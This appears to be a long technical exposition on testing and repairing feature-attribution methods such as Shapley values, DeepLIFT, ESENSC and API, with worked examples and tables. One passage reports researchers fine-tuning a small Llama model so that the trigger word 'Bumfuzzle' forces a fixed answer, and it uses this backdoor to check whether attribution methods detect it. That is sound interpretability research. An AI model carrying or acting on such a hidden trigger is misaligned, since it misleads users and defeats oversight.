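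This test can give wrong results for redundant inputs if it varies them one at a time. When both smoke detectors have tripped, changing either one leaves the alarm on, so both look unused. The test then counts their Shapley values of 1/2 as two errors and finds no errors in their Occlusion-1 scores, which are both 0 and fail to explain the alarm. Because it only counts mismatches, it also treats a tiny misplaced score the same as a large one.

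### Benchmarks with known answers

An analyst who writes the function knows all its effects and can compare the scores with an answer worked out by hand. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) provide a library of such tests in *XAI-Units*. They set the weights of small networks by hand so that each shows one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum, an interaction or a cancellation. They ran seven attribution methods on 1,000 synthetic cases per network and repeated this in five trials.

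In one of the tests, some inputs add the same amount to every class's raw score. The softmax function cancels this shift, so these inputs do not affect the class probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured the mean squared score that each method gave these inputs. It was 62.9 for DeepLIFT and 0.000 for every other method.

Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used attribution library. DeepLIFT's original paper recommends a normalisation step for explanations of raw scores, but Captum applied it to explanations of probabilities. When they applied the step to raw scores, the error fell to 0.000. Explaining raw scores without normalisation gave an error of 0.991. That figure need not indicate a fault, because the shared inputs do change each raw score. Whether an input is unused depends on which output the method explains.

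The reference answers for the interaction tests are less suitable. Suppose an input x has a weight of 1 when a category c is 0 and a weight of 3 when c is 1. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 3. The independent effect of x contributes 1 and the interaction effect contributes 2. Lee and colleagues compute their answer by removing x first, so x gets all 3 points and c gets none. The Shapley values are 2 for x and 1 for c. Both answers satisfy the two requirements, but the benchmark counts the Shapley values as wrong.

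The cancellation test reverses the order of removal. Suppose x adds 1 and c cancels it. The benchmark's answer is then 1 for x and −1 for c, while the Shapley values are 1/2 and −1/2. Scores of 0 and 0 also satisfy both requirements, because they assign the whole interaction effect of −1 to x.

The table shows the mean squared error of six methods against these answers and the answers for a logical AND.

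| Method | Interaction | Cancellation | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.094 |
| sampled Shapley values | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.355 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.064 |

The errors in the first two columns do not show whether a method meets the requirements. For AND, the answer key matches the Shapley value. KernelSHAP and sampled Shapley values both estimate that value, so KernelSHAP's much larger error probably comes from estimation.

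A test of the two requirements would have to accept every permitted division of the interaction effects. If all shares lie between 0 and 1, an input's score can be no lower than its independent effect plus all the negative interaction effects that involve it, and no higher than its independent effect plus all the positive ones. In the study room example, the book must therefore score between 3 and 5, and the window must score exactly 0. Rescaled Occlusion-1 scores pass the sum check but fail this test because they give the book 2.78.

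### Planting an interaction

To measure the shares themselves, the analyst can add a known interaction to the model. This follows from the weighted-sum formula if the method is linear. Choose a set S and let

g = product of (x(j) − b(j)) over all j in S.

This product is zero whenever any member of S is at its baseline value, so the interaction effect of S is its only effect. Score the model f, then score f + c·g for some constant c. By linearity, the effects of f cancel in the difference, which leaves

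w(i,S) = (score of i after planting − score of i before) / (c·g(x)).

The denominator of each share is how much planting changes the output at the actual input. A nonzero share for an input outside S shows unrelated allocation, and shares that do not sum to 1 show incomplete allocation.

For example, adding desk·lamp to the study-room formula raises the output from 5 to 6. The scores and shares below are in the order book, desk, lamp, window.

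| Method | Scores before | Scores after | Shares | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 3.67, 1.17, 1.17, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 |
| Occlusion-1 | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 5, 3, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| RISE | 3.5, 2, 2, 1.75 | 3.75, 2.5, 2.5, 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value meets both requirements. Occlusion-1 credits only the desk and the lamp but counts their interaction twice. RISE fails both because the book and the window also get credit.

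If the method is not linear, the measured shares depend on f and c, as they do for Occlusion-1 scores rescaled to the correct total. With c = 1, planting the interaction lowers the book's score by 0.05, although the book takes no part in it. With c = 10, the book's measured share is −0.02 instead of −0.05. Repeating the test with several values of c can therefore reveal a method that corrects its total by rescaling.

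The result can also depend on the size of the planted set. The Banzhaf value passes for any pair, but for a triple its shares sum to only 3/4 of the interaction effect. Testing with a plain product doesn't reveal how a method divides x1²·x2. For methods that sample masks, both runs should use the same masks, or sampling noise will distort the difference between their scores.

To test methods that pass credit backward, the analyst must build the new term into the network, and the scores can depend on how this is done. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(desk + lamp − 1) equals desk·lamp. With the ReLU version, the basic LRP rule gives the desk and the lamp each full credit for the term, because the bias of −1 receives none. With a multiplication layer, AttnLRP's rule gives them half each. The test therefore evaluates a rule together with a particular network, which is appropriate for methods that lack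 implementation invariance.

### Measuring a real model's interactions

Planting an interaction shows how a method divides it, but not which interactions the model already contains. Measuring all of those requires the model's output for every subset of inputs. With 20 inputs, that takes 1,048,576 runs per case, or almost three hours at 100 runs per second. With 30 inputs, it would take about four months.

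Computing effects only for small sets saves most of this work, because the effect of a set depends only on the outputs for its own subsets. With 20 inputs, all effects of up to two inputs need 211 runs, and all effects of up to three need 1,351. Comparing the sum of these effects with the output change gives a rough check for effects of larger sets. In the study room, the effects of single inputs and pairs add up to only 3 of the 5 points, so some larger set must have an effect. If the totals matched, larger sets could still have effects that cancel out.

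Grouping inputs also reduces the number of runs. Ten sentences need only 1,024 runs, even if they contain 200 words, but any interaction between words in the same sentence then counts as that sentence's independent effect. For larger problems, sparse methods such as ProxySPEX search for a few large terms using thousands of runs. Another option is to measure pairs of inputs in randomly chosen contexts. Each measurement takes four runs, but the average mixes the pair's own effect with those of larger sets that contain it.

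An analyst who has reliable estimates of the effects can use the limits on individual scores and the group sums to check a real model's attribution scores. These checks can find errors, but one set of 20 scores is not enough to determine how a method divided a million possible effects among the inputs.

### When the model may be at fault

A test that compares attribution scores with the inputs a model should use cannot distinguish a bad attribution method from a model that behaves unexpectedly. The original grid game has this weakness, as do tests based on bounding boxes or human-marked evidence. Rao and colleagues built DiFull to avoid it.

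Lee and colleagues' experiments with trained models show how hard the results are to interpret. On images of shapes against varied backgrounds, three attribution methods put about 95% of the credit on the shape for a convolutional network but only about 70% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer uses more distant parts of the image, in which case credit outside the shape could be correct.

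They also fine-tuned two versions of a small Llama model to answer with a fixed token whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Both did so every time in the evaluation. One kept its accuracy of about 50% on maths problems, while the other, which they trained more aggressively on the trigger, fell to 8%. The table shows the scores of the trigger's tokens as a share of all positive scores.

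| Method | Version that kept its maths accuracy | More aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| removing one input at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but the low shares for the first version may be correct. Even if the trigger is enough to produce the fixed token, other words in the prompt may still affect that token's probability.

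Tests that remove the highest-scoring inputs are also ambiguous, since the output may fall only because the altered input is unusual. Retraining the model on altered inputs reduces this problem but evaluates a new model instead of the original. Randomisation tests do not check how a method divides credit among inputs.

Two tests can prove that an attribution method is at fault without requiring an understanding of the rest of the model. The first plants an interaction in the model. This works for linear methods because the unknown effects of the original model cancel. The second checks the scores of inputs that provably cannot affect the output.

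### A reporting checklist

Many of these tests give different results for different baselines, perturbations or software settings, so readers need to know which ones a study used. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items:

1. the model and the exact output that the scores explain;
2. what counts as one input, and any processing of the scores for display;
3. the baseline or set of baselines;
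4. the value function or distribution of perturbations;
5. the path or sampling strategy;
6. the axioms that the method does and does not satisfy;
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the approximation error;
8. the result of a randomisation test;
9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failure modes that apply.

They present it as a proposal, not an established standard, and illustrate it with two short examples. One describes TreeSHAP scores for a credit-risk model with 14 inputs. It specifies 1,000 reference samples and the marginal value function, so a reader can tell that an unused input should score zero. It also reports an infidelity of 0.012 for small random noise. That number is weak evidence of how the method divides interactions, because small changes near the actual input may leave most interactions intact.

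The sixth item could cover both requirements, since linearity, the dummy property and completeness together imply them. But Sarpong and Commey note that their table of axioms describes the standard form of each method and that software may differ. Captum's version of DeepLIFT did, and someone who read only the axioms would not have noticed. A study that depends on interactions could therefore also add an unused input and plant an interaction, then report the input's score and the shares from the interaction, using the same software that produced its results.

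## Repairs, and what they leave undecided

When scores fail the sum check, the obvious repair is to adjust them until they add up. In the study room, the Occlusion-1 scores sum to 9, but the output changes by only 5. The surplus of 4 can be removed in several ways, some of which give credit to uninvolved inputs.

| Repair | book | desk | lamp | window | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
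| multiply every score by 5/9 | 2.78 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 | 5 |
| subtract 1 from every score | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| ESENSC | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 5 |

Rescaling leaves the window at zero, but it cuts the book's score below the 3 points that the book produces alone.

Rescaling is even less reliable when scores have different signs. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one input alone lowers the output by 3, another alone raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 1. The single effects sum to −1, so rescaling them to a total of 1 multiplies both by −1. The input that lowers the output then scores 3, and the one that raises it scores −2. In a second example, single effects of 10 and −9 are rescaled to sum to 15, which turns them into 150 and −135.

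Spreading the surplus equally avoids these extremes, but it charges the window 1 point for a surplus that the other three objects created.

### Spreading the surplus over fewer inputs

ESENSC, the method Hiraki and colleagues propose, first averages each input's removal score and restoration score. In the study room, the averages are 4, 1, 1 and 0. The method then divides the remaining surplus or shortfall equally among only the active inputs, which are those with at least one nonzero score. Here the surplus is 1, so the scores for the book, the desk and the lamp each fall by a third of a point. The results are exactly the Shapley values.

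Averaging the two scores before spreading the surplus gives each member of a pair half of the pair's effect, so pairs add nothing to that surplus. ESENSC therefore equals the Shapley value whenever no effect involves more than two inputs. It needs 2n + 2 runs of the model for n inputs, or 1,026 runs for 512 inputs.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, except when there are exactly three inputs, ESENSC is the only method that satisfies five axioms:

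- the scores sum to the output change;
- an input that never changes the value function scores zero;
- if no effect involves more than two inputs, the scores are the Shapley values;
- if two active inputs' marginal contributions differ by the same amounts in two games with the same active inputs, their scores also differ by the same amount in both;
- the scores depend on the model's output for at most 2n + 2 sets of inputs.

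The Shapley value satisfies the first four. With four or more inputs it breaks the last, because it uses every set.

Linearity is missing from this list, and without it the dummy property and completeness do not rule out unrelated allocation. Adding a small term, 0.1·window, to the study-room formula makes the window active. The allocation then subtracts a quarter of the surplus from the window's score, giving 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15, although the window raises the output. As the term shrinks, the score approaches −0.25, then jumps to 0 when the term disappears. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge this kind of discontinuity.

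The test for active inputs can also miss inputs that matter. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are present, plus another 1 when x4 is present. Restoring any one of the first three when all inputs are absent, or removing it when all are present, doesn't change the output. ESENSC therefore treats all three as inactive and gives x4 the whole output change of 2. The Shapley values for x1 to x4 are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1.

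Such cases may be rare in practice. Hiraki and colleagues tested ESENSC on a neural network and on boosted decision trees trained to predict California house prices, adding random inputs to the original eight. For up to 16 inputs, they could compute exact Shapley values for comparison. ESENSC's scores were close to the exact values in size and rank, often closer than those from common sampling methods. Permutation sampling deviated more than ESENSC in some settings, even with about ten times as many runs. Rescaling methods deviated widely. A second dataset, on credit risk, gave similar results.

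The researchers also prove that, when all inputs are active, each score differs from its Shapley value by at most half the summed sizes of the effects involving three to n − 1 inputs. The close agreement therefore suggests that these effects were small or largely offset each other in these models. It gives little reason to expect the same for images or text, and Hiraki and colleagues leave non-tabular data to future work.

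### Complete scores that still disagree

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both meet the two requirements but can split the credit differently. For x1²·x2·x3², with every input at 1 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives shares of 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/3. Choosing between these splits requires a further argument.

One argument for Integrated Gradients is that the output responds more strongly to x1 than to x2. But this depends on how the analyst measures the inputs. If x1 is the radius of a pipe, an equivalent model could take the squared radius instead. The term would then contain that input only to the first power, and the shares would become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The Shapley value would stay the same because it compares only the baseline with the actual input, but it ignores what the model does between those two points.

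Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, tie the choice to the analyst's question. The analyst picks a quantity to explain, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", and a distribution of inputs to explain it over. An input's influence is the average slope of that quantity over the distribution. Leino and colleagues prove that only measures of this form satisfy their axioms, but the axioms do not determine the distribution. For the same term, three distributions give these influences:

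| Distribution | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the actual input only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| evenly along the line from baseline to input | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| each input independently and evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Only the middle row divides up the output change of 1. The other two rows are valid measures of sensitivity, so a good reason for choosing a distribution does not by itself justify treating the resulting scores as shares of that change.

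### Tuning the shares

Tang and colleagues object to fixing the shares in advance, as the Shapley value does with its equal split. Their method, TaylorPODA, gives each independent effect to its own input but adjusts the shares of the interaction effects for each case. It looks for shares that minimise the area under a prediction-recovery curve, which shows how far the output is from the full-input output as one restores the inputs in order of importance. A smaller area means the top-ranked inputs recover the prediction sooner.

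This objective depends only on the order of the scores. In the study room, restoring the book leaves an error of 2, adding the desk doesn't change it, and adding the lamp reduces it to 0. With shares between 0 and 1, the book scores at least 3 and neither the desk nor the lamp can score more than 2. Any split that gives both the desk and the lamp some credit therefore produces the same curve. The scores 3.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0 are no better than 3, 1, 1 and 0, so tuning does not determine how much credit the book should get.

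Tang and colleagues compared TaylorPODA with occlusion, Shapley-based methods and LIME, and described its results as competitive. A small recovery area would be weak evidence that the shares are correct, since the method selects them to make that area small. Tuning can also break symmetry by giving different scores to two inputs with identical roles if that improves the order.

### Redundant inputs and the fixed total

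Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, question the fixed total itself. They argue that it makes redundant inputs look unimportant. Their example has eight inputs, each 0 or 1:

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8).

With all inputs present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Alone, x8 produces 7 and x4 produces 4. But x8 has a lower Shapley value (2.5) than x4 (3.25), because x5, x6 and x7 can each produce 6 without x8, while no other input comes close to replacing x4.

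Saturation has the same effect. In another of their examples, two inputs feed into a sigmoid, a function that levels off for large values. Either input alone nearly saturates it, so they split a gain of about 5 between them. The stronger one scores 2.51, less than the 3.73 of an input that has almost no competition in a second sigmoid.

Chang and colleagues propose Aggregated Positive Interactions (API). They rewrite the Shapley value as an input's independent effect plus a weighted sum of its pairwise interactions, each measured with some set of other inputs present. API drops the negative interactions from this sum, so it equals the Shapley value when no interactions are negative.

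In the eight-input example, every pairwise interaction is negative or zero, so API returns the independent effects, which are 1, 1, 1 and 4 for the first group and 6, 6, 6 and 7 for the second. Now x8 ranks above x4, but the scores sum to 32, almost three times the output change. Because they measure the effect each input could have alone, they no longer divide the inputs' joint effect among them.

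Scores can also put x8 first while keeping the total. If x4 and x8 are switched on before the others, and each input is credited with the change it causes, x4 scores 4, x8 scores 7 and the other six score 0. These scores sum to 11 and meet both requirements. The ranking that Chang and colleagues criticise therefore comes from combining a fixed total with equal splitting. The drawback of the alternative is that x5 scores 0, although it would produce 6 alone.

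Dropping negative interactions also hides inputs that block others. In x1 − x1·x2, with both inputs at 1, API gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0, although x2 cancels the entire effect of x1. Chang and colleagues warn that removing all negative interactions can misrepresent inputs in tasks such as regression, where a fall in the output is informative. They suggest deciding how to treat negative interactions based on the task.

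The researchers tested API on two image classifiers and a BERT language model trained to classify film reviews. In one negative review, approximate Shapley values highlighted only "hardly be", while API highlighted the longer phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". API's image maps were more concentrated, although KernelSHAP sometimes did better when the researchers added the highest-scoring patches or removed the lowest-scoring ones. Concentrated maps are easier to read, but that doesn't establish how much credit each patch should get.

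### Starting without the axioms

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that completeness and the dummy property are too restrictive. Together they fix the scores of any function that uses only one input, giving that input the whole output change and the others zero. Adding linearity makes the scores of a smooth function equal the slope at a chosen point times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the function's curvature. The paper therefore keeps only linearity. It assigns scores to functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then builds scores for other models by adding boxes.

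The result depends on the scores assigned to the boxes. In the paper's introductory example, which has two inputs between 0 and 1, an input's score is the model's average output when that input is fixed and the other varies uniformly. For f = x1 at (1, 1), x1 gets a score of 1 and the unused x2 gets 1/2. RISE also credits unused inputs, for the same reason. Scoring the boxes differently gives other methods, but linearity alone does not prevent a method from crediting inputs the model doesn't use.

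### Scores and small changes

Several theorems set limits on what any attribution scores can do. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether someone can use scores to infer how a model behaves near the actual input, for example whether raising an applicant's income would raise her loan score. Their main theorem has four premises:

- the method is complete;
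- the method is linear in a limited sense: if a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone;
- the input can vary continuously near its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood;
- the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with many different behaviours farther away, as large ReLU networks can.

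Under these premises, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to tell two local behaviours apart better than random guessing for every model in the class. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two premises.

The single-input functions x and 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 the first function has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of −1. The score correctly measures the change from the baseline, but it does not show whether increasing x further would raise the output. Similarly, the input to x − x² gets a score of 0 at x = 1, where the slope is −1.

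One reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and training may rarely produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate this and also report failures on average, for randomly chosen polynomials and in experiments on eight standard datasets. Another fair reply is that the theorem tests scores on a question they were not designed to answer, but users often rely on the scores to answer it. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival.

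The failure in the theorem occurs even with one input and no interactions, so the theorem does not show that complete and linear methods divide interaction effects wrongly. It also does not apply if the model is known to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend using the gradient for very small changes to the input, and running the model on many changed inputs to answer the question directly when the changes are larger.

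### Rankings that survive retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider all the models that the same training procedure could produce, rather than a single model. They study rankings of inputs by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score across many cases, and ask for three properties. A faithful ranking agrees with the scores of the model it explains, a stable ranking stays the same after retraining, and a complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. "Complete" here does not refer to scores summing to a total.

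The main premise of the impossibility proof is that retraining can reverse the order of any two inputs in a correlated group, so some trained models give the first a higher score and others the second. Suppose income and debt are two such inputs. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for every model. But some model gives debt the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

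Caraker and colleagues argue from symmetry that if the data and the training procedure treat two correlated inputs alike, chance decides which one the model favours. The premise almost contains this conclusion, so the result matters only where the premise holds. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. However, correlation alone does not make rankings unstable. If one of two weakly correlated inputs has a far larger effect, nearly every trained model will rank it first. Their computer-checked proof confirms the deduction but not that real data satisfy the premise.

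Their remedy is to average the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and report inputs with nearly equal scores as tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may differ from what the deployed model does. Suppose income and debt carry the same information, half of the trained models use only income, and the other half use only debt. The average scores are equal, so whichever model the lender deploys, the input it ignores still gets half of the credit. Reporting a tie is reasonable when studying the training procedure, but not when explaining why this lender's model refused an applicant.

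Caraker and colleagues also say that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues proves completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This misreads the theorem, which is about methods that have both properties.

### One number per input

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that does concern interactions. The paper requires the scores to predict the model's output for every subset of inputs, not just the full set. The insertion error of a subset is the gap between the output change the subset produces and the sum of its members' scores. The total error is the sum of these gaps over all subsets.

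For x1·x2 with both inputs at 1, each input alone produces 0 but the two together produce 1. Each score should therefore be 0, yet the two should sum to 1, so the total error is at least 1 whatever the scores are. The Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 reach this minimum, but so do scores of 1 and 0, or 0 and 0, so the total error can't be used to choose between them.

The theorem covers sums of two products in which a third of the inputs appear in both products, such as x1·x2 + x2·x3, and gives a lower bound on the total error. When You and colleagues computed this bound for increasing numbers of inputs, it grew roughly exponentially. They fitted an exponential curve to the computed values but did not prove that the growth continues.

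The growth in total error also sounds worse than it is, because each additional input doubles the number of subsets. With 30 inputs, all-zero scores have a total error of 2,048 over about a billion subsets, so their average error is almost zero even though they explain nothing. Someone who only wants to divide the change between the baseline and the full input can also argue that intermediate subsets are irrelevant to that task.

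The positive half of the result, which is more useful, shows that scores for groups can predict every subset exactly, with one group for each term of the polynomial. For x1·x2 + x2·x3, the groups {1,2} and {2,3} each score 1, which is the undivided interaction effect of that pair.

### Leaving the effects unsplit

Reporting effects this way removes the need to choose shares. The study-room explanation becomes "3 points from the book, and 2 more from the desk, lamp and book together". This is about as short as a list of four scores and contains more information.

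Redundancy makes such reports much longer. The eight-input function of Chang and colleagues consists of two maxima but has 30 nonzero effects. The second group alone has four independent effects, six pair effects of −6, four triple effects of +6 and one effect of −6 for all four inputs. These fifteen effects sum correctly to 7, but few readers would recognise a maximum in them.

A shorter alternative is to report the range of scores that the two requirements allow when all shares lie between 0 and 1. The range is 3 to 5 for the book in the study room, but −17 to 25 for x8 in the eight-input function. Ranges are therefore informative when there are few interactions and nearly useless when many inputs are redundant.

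Sum-of-Parts, a method by You and colleagues, keeps the list short by changing the model. It trains one component to choose up to 20 groups, each containing a fifth of the image patches or words, and another to weight them. The original network makes a prediction from each group, and the weighted predictions add up to the final output. The groups affect accuracy. On an image-classification task, the original network's error rate rose from 9.7% to 32.7% when it saw only the fifth of the patches that LIME scored highest. The method's developers report that it outperforms earlier models of this kind.

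The resulting explanation is exact for the new model, but not for the original network. The group scores add up correctly, but the weights depend on the whole input, so changing a patch outside a group can still change that group's score.

Computing every effect in an existing model takes 256 runs for the eight-input function, but about 10^120 for an image divided into 400 patches, as in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. In practice an analyst can list only some of the effects, so the explanation needs a remainder for the rest.
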